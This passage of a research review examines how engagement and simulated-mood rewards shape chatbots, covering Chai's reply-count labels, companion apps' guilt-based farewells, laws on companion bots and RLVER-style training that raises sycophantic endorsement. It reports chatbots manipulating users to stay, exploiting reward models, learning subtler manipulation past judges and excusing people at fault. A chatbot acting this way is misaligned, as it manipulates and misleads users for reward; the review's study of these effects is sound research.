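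- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one. They save it for the final answer, so the reward would favour long answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A chatbot could learn to earn approval with such pleasantries, a problem that Meta's engineers compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
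- Ratings differ between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a model can predict them from the activity without judging the reply.
- A happy exchange earlier in the conversation can raise the prediction for a poor reply later on.

These are all reasons to think the signals measure quality badly, and none concerns whether a user who keeps replying is better off. Meta also still uses both predictions to help choose the replies that the chatbot learns to imitate, so they still influence training, though less strongly.

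Another company, Chai, had already used continued conversation much more directly. It runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how its researchers trained a reward model without annotators. Each of the chatbot's replies received a label $y$ according to what the user did next:

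$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the user sent at least } K \text{ more messages}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $K = 1$, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it. Chai trained the reward model on millions of conversations to predict these labels. It then had the unchanged chatbot write several replies to each message (four in some tests) and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, versions of this method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention, the share of new users who came back, by more than 30 per cent.

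Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating. This is often true, but the label counts any reply that ends the conversation as a failure. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. The reply "Sleep well" gets a 0 if she then leaves, while "You're leaving already?" gets a 1 if she writes back to apologise. A reward model trained on enough such exchanges would learn to score the second reply higher, although nobody had asked for characters that make people feel guilty.

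### Emotional appeals at goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and repeated this 1,200 times across the apps. In 37 per cent of cases, the companion responded to the goodbye with one of six tactics, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or role-played physical restraint. Only Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation (a type of company with a stated social purpose), used none of them.

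A goodbye gives an app a convenient cue that the user is about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among very long conversations. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, in which manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little in an app after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may mean only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity and anger at being pressured, not enjoyment. This contradicts the assumption behind Chai's labels, which would count a message as captivating even if it annoyed someone into replying.

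The tactics also hurt the company, because people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. A reward that covered several months might discourage manipulative farewells, much as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. A reward based on the next reply would encourage them, and a seven-day test could miss most of the people who later quit.

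The study doesn't show where the tactics came from. A chatbot might learn them from a reward for engagement, but it might also copy clingy characters in fiction or follow a company's instructions. Comparing the same model before and after training on engagement would help settle this, but only the companies can easily do that.

### Loneliness and dependence

Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion can also relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week.

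Longer trials have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence that companions are not addictive for everyone. But the researchers assigned people to use Replika, and people who seek out a companion because they are lonely may react differently.

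OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger, four-week trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes how they compared a text chatbot with two voice chatbots, one neutral in manner and one engaging. Some participants had personal conversations, some had impersonal ones and the rest chose their own subjects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, whichever version they had. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

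Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Survey answers like these are worrying, but they also can't show whether AI caused the preference.

None of these trials compared a chatbot trained for engagement with an otherwise identical one trained for something else. The engaging voice in the OpenAI trial comes closest, but it differed in manner, not in the reward used to train it. The evidence shows that companions can affect loneliness and that some pressure people to stay, but how much harm comes from training on engagement is still unknown.

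### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want instead

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether users return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. Returning is a form of engagement, and people may return out of habit or dependence as well as for good answers.

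Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. It also says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard describes the aim better than hours of use does, but it is much harder to measure. Both documents state intentions without giving the weights of the signals used in training, so outsiders can't check how closely the rewards match those intentions.

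### Laws on aims, conduct and effects

A law can restrict what a company tries to achieve, what its chatbot does, or what happens to users as a result. As of December 2026, the main rules in China, the European Union and California combine these differently:

| Law | Status | Limits on the aim | Limits on conduct or effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | No service may aim at dependence, psychological control or replacing social contact | Bans on inducing dependence and obstructing exit |
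| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Only together with manipulative methods and significant harm | Applies equally where distorted behaviour is only an effect |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None | Disclosure, a suicide protocol and breaks for minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from July | None | Limits on flattery, emotional reliance and time, for children |

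Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the impairment is the technique's objective or only its effect, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted engagement. But a guilt trip that keeps someone chatting for five more minutes would probably not count as causing significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Neither ban makes training for engagement illegal in itself.

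When California's lawmakers considered SB 243, an analysis for the Legislature described companion chatbots that message inactive users with lines like "I miss you". According to a summary in BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025), an earlier version of the bill included a duty to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage users to engage excessively. The final law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), omits that duty. It requires operators to tell people they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Operators must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

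The second Californian law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces the rules for minors with much more detailed ones. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using disproportionate flattery. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everyone, and that the definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose ones.

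SB 1119 doesn't regulate the training reward, so a company could train a chatbot for engagement and then filter out the forbidden behaviour. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that this would be unreliable, since their chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation when a judge removed the obvious ones. One clause comes closer to regulating training, as it lets operators use a child's personal information from chats only where necessary to provide or maintain the product, keep it safe or comply with the law. A company would struggle to justify training a reward model on those chats to increase use, though it might argue that this maintains the product.

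Only the Chinese measures restrict a provider's aim by itself. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that Article 10 forbids providers from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Article 8 separately bans excessive catering to users that makes them dependent and damages their relationships. Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and must not prolong the conversation to keep them there. The measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from chats.

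Even Article 10 doesn't forbid engagement as a reward. A provider could say that its aim is entertainment and any dependence is a side effect, and the regulator would have to show otherwise. Providers must submit safety assessments that cover training data and hours of use, but the list of required points doesn't include what the model is trained to maximise. The maximum fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although the authorities can also order a service to close. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't apply to providers outside China. Meta's characters, which run on apps that China blocks, would then fall outside the one law that restricts a companion's aims.

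## Language models rewarded with a simulated user's mood

Companion apps mostly reward chatbots for signs that a user will keep using the app. A few research groups instead reward a numerical rating of the user's mood, reported by a second language model that plays the user. This gives the chatbot an incentive, by design, to control the user's mood, and the results depend on which ways of improving that mood the training favours.

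### Sentiment as one reward among several

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on a fixed collection of recorded conversations, so the chatbots did not experiment on people while they learned. They extracted several rewards from the recordings, including one for positive sentiment in what users wrote, and then tested the trained chatbots in live conversations.

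Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, applied the idea to an assistant that searches a database and makes bookings. At each turn the assistant drafts several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each one with an emotion that counts as +1, 0 or −1. The reward for draft $i$, which they call the emotion advantage, compares its score $m_i$ with the other drafts:

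$$A_i = \frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drafts' scores. Suppose an angry user reacts to four drafts with −1, −1, −1 and 0. The last draft gets a reward of about 1.7, although it only brought the user to neutral. If a cheerful user reacts with +1, +1, 0 and 0, the two better drafts each get only 1. The assistant is therefore rewarded for improving a user's mood but not for talking to someone who was already happy.

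Feng and colleagues compared this reward with one for completing the task:

| Training | Tasks completed | Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human operators | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| The same, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels and sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
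| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The assistant rewarded only for sentiment had the happiest simulated users but completed the fewest tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated users could react well even to replies with invented or incomplete information. A false booking confirmation similarly pleased the raters in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. With a different underlying model, however, the sentiment reward alone raised task completion from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent.

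About 100 people then rated each of three systems. Users of the assistant with both rewards reported slightly better moods than users of the assistant that only imitated operators (4.22 against 4.05 out of 5), but the paper reports statistical significance only for the comparison with an older system. The test did not include the assistant trained on sentiment alone.

### How *RLVER* scores a conversation

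Tencent's *RLVER* drops the practical task and rewards only the mood. Each training conversation works as follows:

1. A language model invents a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking.
2. It writes a background story about the character's problem, including what they have already tried and which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood. The story also contains a hidden intention, which is what the character really wants from the conversation.
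3. The chatbot receives instructions to talk to this character as a friend. Its stated goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer".
4. After each reply, the simulator works through what the reply means, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels. It then moves the mood score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
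5. The simulator writes the character's next message in a tone that suits the new mood, without revealing the hidden intention. A character who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, and one whose mood falls very low breaks off the conversation.
6. The final score sets the reward for the whole conversation.

The 500 training characters have eight hidden intentions:

| What the character wants | Characters |
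|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in reflecting on themselves | 66 |
| A critical analysis of what went wrong | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not simple comfort | 64 |
| An attentive listener | 63 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 100 new characters. The best version wrote a private plan before each reply. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 with training, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Its mathematics score fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

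Training made praise and deep empathy much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare. *RLVER* presents this as a sign that the reward stops the model from falling back on easy advice. But 184 of the 500 characters want advice or some kind of analysis, so one might have expected more of both. Another possible explanation is that every character is told, in the simulator's instructions, that the goal of talking is emotional satisfaction.

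### What "verifiable" means here

*RLVER* stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable" comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. There is no known solution to check a mood against, but *RLVER* calls its scores verifiable because they follow from written reasoning steps tied to the character's profile. A reader can check whether the simulator followed its script, but not whether a real person would have felt better or been better off.

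The paper cites evidence that the scores agree with a standard psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This supports using the simulator to compare existing chatbots. It is weaker support for using its scores as a reward, because training can produce replies that raise the score without the qualities the questionnaire measures.

The benchmark can't settle this, because it uses the same simulator and the same eight intentions as the training. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, tested the *RLVER* model again with three other language models as judges. They also used EQBench3, a separate test of emotional intelligence based on role-play and the analysis of transcripts:

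| Judge | *RLVER*'s benchmark, before and after training | EQBench3, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 |

On the original benchmark, the model still gained 33 to 46 points with the new judges, compared with 66 points in Tencent's own test. On EQBench3, it gained almost nothing. The training clearly taught the model to do well in this kind of conversation, but there is little evidence that it taught a more general skill.

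The choice of simulator also affects how well a model learns. The Tencent researchers built a more demanding simulator, whose characters revealed less about themselves and responded well to 33 per cent of supportive strategies instead of 52 per cent. Models trained with it did worse, even when they were tested on the demanding characters. In that test, the version that plans scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 when it was trained with the easier simulator. The researchers reasonably suggest that a weak model learns little from users it can rarely please. But a developer who selects a simulator by the resulting scores may end up with simulated users who are easily pleased, including by general encouragement that misses what they wanted.

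### The share of users who want validation

*RLVER* uses varied characters partly to prevent the model from exploiting a single preference. The mix of characters also has its own effect, which Zhang and colleagues measured in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. Of the 500 characters, 123 (24.6 per cent) want praise or want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Chatbots can learn to target such users when they can identify them, but *RLVER* hides the characters' intentions from the model. A chatbot could still try to infer who wants validation, or it could become more willing to take everyone's side.

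Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model in *RLVER*'s environment, with validation-seekers making up 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent of the users. Each trained chatbot then answered 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged half the writers to be at fault. Two other language models counted a reply as an endorsement if it said the writer was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed, the language models' labels matched theirs at least 96 per cent of the time.

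The original model endorsed 34 per cent of the writers who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34 to 36 per cent. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that figure by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. At *RLVER*'s own mix, the increase would be roughly 8 to 11 points.

Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect of training with validation-seekers. When writers who were at fault asked to be told directly if they were wrong, training still raised endorsement by 11 points on average, compared with 13 points without the request. The original model had also barely responded to such requests, so training did not remove a protection that had worked before.

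The effect persists without the mood score. In another version, a language model rated each whole conversation without seeing the user's hidden intention or mood score, using instructions that didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50 per cent increased endorsement of writers who were at fault and asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 when the mood score was the reward. The rater could see from the user's messages whether the user was pleased, so the wish for validation probably still influenced the reward.

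### A lower bar or worse judgement

A chatbot might endorse people who are at fault more often because it no longer replies to them differently than to people who did nothing wrong, or because it has become more willing to endorse anyone. Researchers can separate these two causes using signal-detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions.

Imagine that a chatbot gives each story a score for how blameless the writer seems. The scores average 1 for writers who are not at fault and 0 for those who are, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The chatbot endorses everyone whose score is above some bar. In this invented example, two quite different changes have the same effect on writers at fault:

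| Chatbot | Endorses writers not at fault | Endorses writers at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bar at 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Bar lowered to 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Bar at 0, but both groups now average 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the scores are as informative as before and only the bar has moved. In the third, the scores no longer contain any information about fault. Comparing both groups reveals which change has happened. If $H$ is the share of blameless writers the chatbot endorses and $F$ the share of writers at fault, then

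$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the bar, measured from the midpoint between them. Lowering the bar in the example leaves $d'$ at 1 and moves $c$ from 0 to −0.5.

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent lowered the criterion by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, so the chatbots endorsed more people in both groups. Discrimination between the groups did not fall, and may have risen slightly.

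Whether this is harmful overall depends on whether it is worse to endorse someone who was at fault or to fail to endorse someone who was blameless. The original model failed to endorse 39 per cent of the writers whom the forum considered blameless, and training at *RLVER*'s mix reduced that to between 22 and 33 per cent. Endorsing writers more readily may be better for those who unfairly blame themselves, but it is hard to defend for those who were at fault and had asked to be told so.

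### Why everyone gets the same treatment

An example with invented mood scores shows how a minority can set the bar for everyone:

| | User wants validation | User wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot takes their side | 90 | 60 |
| Chatbot points out a fault | 40 | 70 |

If a share $s$ of users want validation and the chatbot can't tell who they are, the average final moods are

$$\text{take their side: } 60 + 30s \qquad \text{point out a fault: } 70 - 30s$$

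Taking everyone's side earns more reward once $s$ is above one sixth. The minority has this much influence because its members' moods differ by 50 points between the two replies, while other users' moods differ by 10. In practice the change is more gradual, because people's stories and reactions vary.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses the term "hidden context" for information missing from preference data, such as what kind of person made each choice. In their theory, a reward model trained without this information combines people's choices between answers like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives. A mood reward also combines the reactions of different kinds of people, but it gives extra weight to those who react strongly.

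They propose estimating the spread of scores that an answer might receive, instead of only the average. A wide spread indicates that people disagree for some unseen reason, so the developer can avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. In the example with invented moods, though, this caution would make matters worse. The lowest mood is 60 if the chatbot takes everyone's side and 40 if it points out faults, so protecting the least satisfied users means taking everyone's side.

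The training conversations fit this explanation. A user's first message predicted their goal 63 per cent of the time, only a little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. During training, the rate at which the chatbot endorsed characters who wanted self-reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 per cent.

When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the chatbot no longer had to compromise and learned to target validation-seekers. It endorsed writers who were at fault but not seeking validation 5 to 33 points less often than the original model did, depending on the run and the judge. But its endorsements tracked fault no better than the original model's, because they depended mainly on what the user had asked for. In the one run that marked each type of user with a meaningless tag, the chatbot did not learn to target users. Chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues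 did learn to do so from notes about favourite colours, so it is unclear what kind of cue is enough.

### Released models and possible fixes

The trained Qwen models' endorsement of writers who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points, but ordinary tests did not reveal this change. On a public sycophancy test, the models stayed within about 4 points of the original. Scores on EQBench3 did not rise or fall with the share of simulated users who sought validation. A third test counts warmth as validation even when the reply also tells the writer what they did wrong, so it can't distinguish a kind reply from one that excuses the writer.

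Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic models that other groups had released. Five of the six usable models endorsed writers more often than the models they were built from did when the writers were at fault and had asked for honesty. The rate rose most in Kardia-R1, from 30 to 64 per cent, and by only 3 to 6 points in one *RLVER* model. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. Each released model differs from its original in training data, reward and method, so this comparison can't show that validation-seeking users caused the increases.

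The controlled experiments are better evidence of cause, but they cover one kind of simulated user and mostly one small model. Results varied considerably between runs. In two runs with 50 per cent validation-seekers, the model's endorsement of writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty rose by 11 and 21 points. A Llama model also showed the effect, but its endorsement rose by 6 points in one run without any validation-seekers. Nobody has tested whether the reactions of real users would have the same effect.

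The results of penalising the chatbot for endorsing people varied from run to run. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest checking the mix of users, reporting it along with the reward, and perhaps adding users who like being challenged. This is sensible, but no mix is neutral. Adding enough users of that kind could produce a chatbot that criticises people who did nothing wrong, so someone still has to decide when criticism is warranted.

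### Hostile users and changing needs

*RLVER*'s characters are mostly cooperative. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models in 480 conversations with simulated users who manipulated the chatbot, grew more hostile or pressed for unconditional validation. The best-known version, which plans before it replies, scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected 47 per cent more hidden intentions.

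The models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's changing emotions. S K and colleagues conclude that training made the chatbot better at improving a simulated user's mood without measurably improving its ability to follow that mood. They limit this conclusion to their family of simulators. The high score doesn't show that the chatbot stays candid under pressure, since the study didn't test whether it endorsed people who were at fault.

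*Echo-N1* (2025) instead uses two learned reward models, one for empathy and one for how human the chatbot sounds, and reports stable training with large improvements. *RLVER* had avoided learned reward models because chatbots can exploit errors in them, as V12 of Meta's chat characters did. Two models are harder to exploit than one, but a natural and sympathetic reply that excuses bad behaviour might satisfy both.

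Huang and colleagues object that most methods reward the same qualities throughout a conversation, although a person may need comfort at first and practical help later. Their method, CARE, writes a new scoring guide before each reply. The guide weighs three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding the situation), affective (recognising the feelings) and proactive (helping the person move forward). If $w_d$ is the weight of each kind and $\bar s_d$ is the reply's average score for it, the reward is

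$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar s_d$$

Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 on the three kinds, and a practical one scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented):

| Weights (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Comforting reply | Practical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Early: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Late: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the guides on about 1,500 examples and 2,800 comparisons in which people chose the better of two replies. Replacing *RLVER*'s mood reward with theirs raised the score on *RLVER*'s benchmark to between 91 and 99, depending on the judge. It also raised the EQBench3 score by 6 to 16 points, so the improvement extended beyond one simulator.

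CARE rewards the quality of each reply instead of the simulated user's reaction to it, which removes the most direct incentive to please the user. Helping someone see their situation differently can include telling them they were wrong, but none of the three kinds of empathy is about whether the user is right. The guides also learn from human preferences, which sometimes favour agreement with mistaken claims.

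### Does warmth cost accuracy?

A chatbot that learns to improve people's moods usually becomes warmer, and researchers disagree about whether warmth itself makes a model less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, argues that it does. They trained models on 1,617 ChatGPT conversations whose answers they had rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep every fact, acknowledge the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. These models were less accurate and more sycophantic, particularly when users expressed emotions. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

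Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, point out that any further training can damage a model, especially if the new material differs from the tasks in the test. They trained three models on a larger set of such conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm ones. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
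|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek, school mathematics | 82% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek, factual recall | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| Qwen, factual recall | 54% | 49% | 45% |

Training on the original answers often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones, so warmth can't explain most of these losses. The last row is an exception.

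Shi and colleagues then used training questions that resembled the tests. One version of the answers was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the subject, with direct answers in mathematics, firm ones to mistaken users and warm ones for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest responses fell in all three models after uniformly warm training:

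| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

This test has only 125 questions, and a firm answer may differ from a warm one in content as well as tone. Even so, the results support a narrower version of Ibrahim and colleagues' claim, that using a warm tone for everything can make a model less honest. The title of Shi and colleagues' paper fairly describes the model's accuracy but overstates its honesty.

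The two groups also differ on what happens when users are emotional. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to factual questions, and found that this made models more honest and usually slightly less sycophantic. Medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred emotional users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions.

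Both groups mainly studied models that imitate warm answers, which is different from rewarding a model for its effect on someone's mood. Shi and colleagues did one run of reinforcement learning, in which they rewarded replies mostly for how empathetic another model judged them to be. Counselling quality rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and mathematics was unchanged, but factual recall fell from 35 to 29 per cent and honesty under pressure from 26 to 20 per cent. They did no second run with a different reward, so the extra training itself could have caused these losses. *RLVER* tested only mathematics, programming and instruction-following, so it would not have detected similar losses.

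A reply can be warm and still name something the writer did wrong. People labelled 52 such replies for Zhang and colleagues, and the language models misclassified only 7 of them as endorsements. A reward could favour such replies, but a user who wants to hear that they did nothing wrong will report a better mood after a reply that leaves the fault out.
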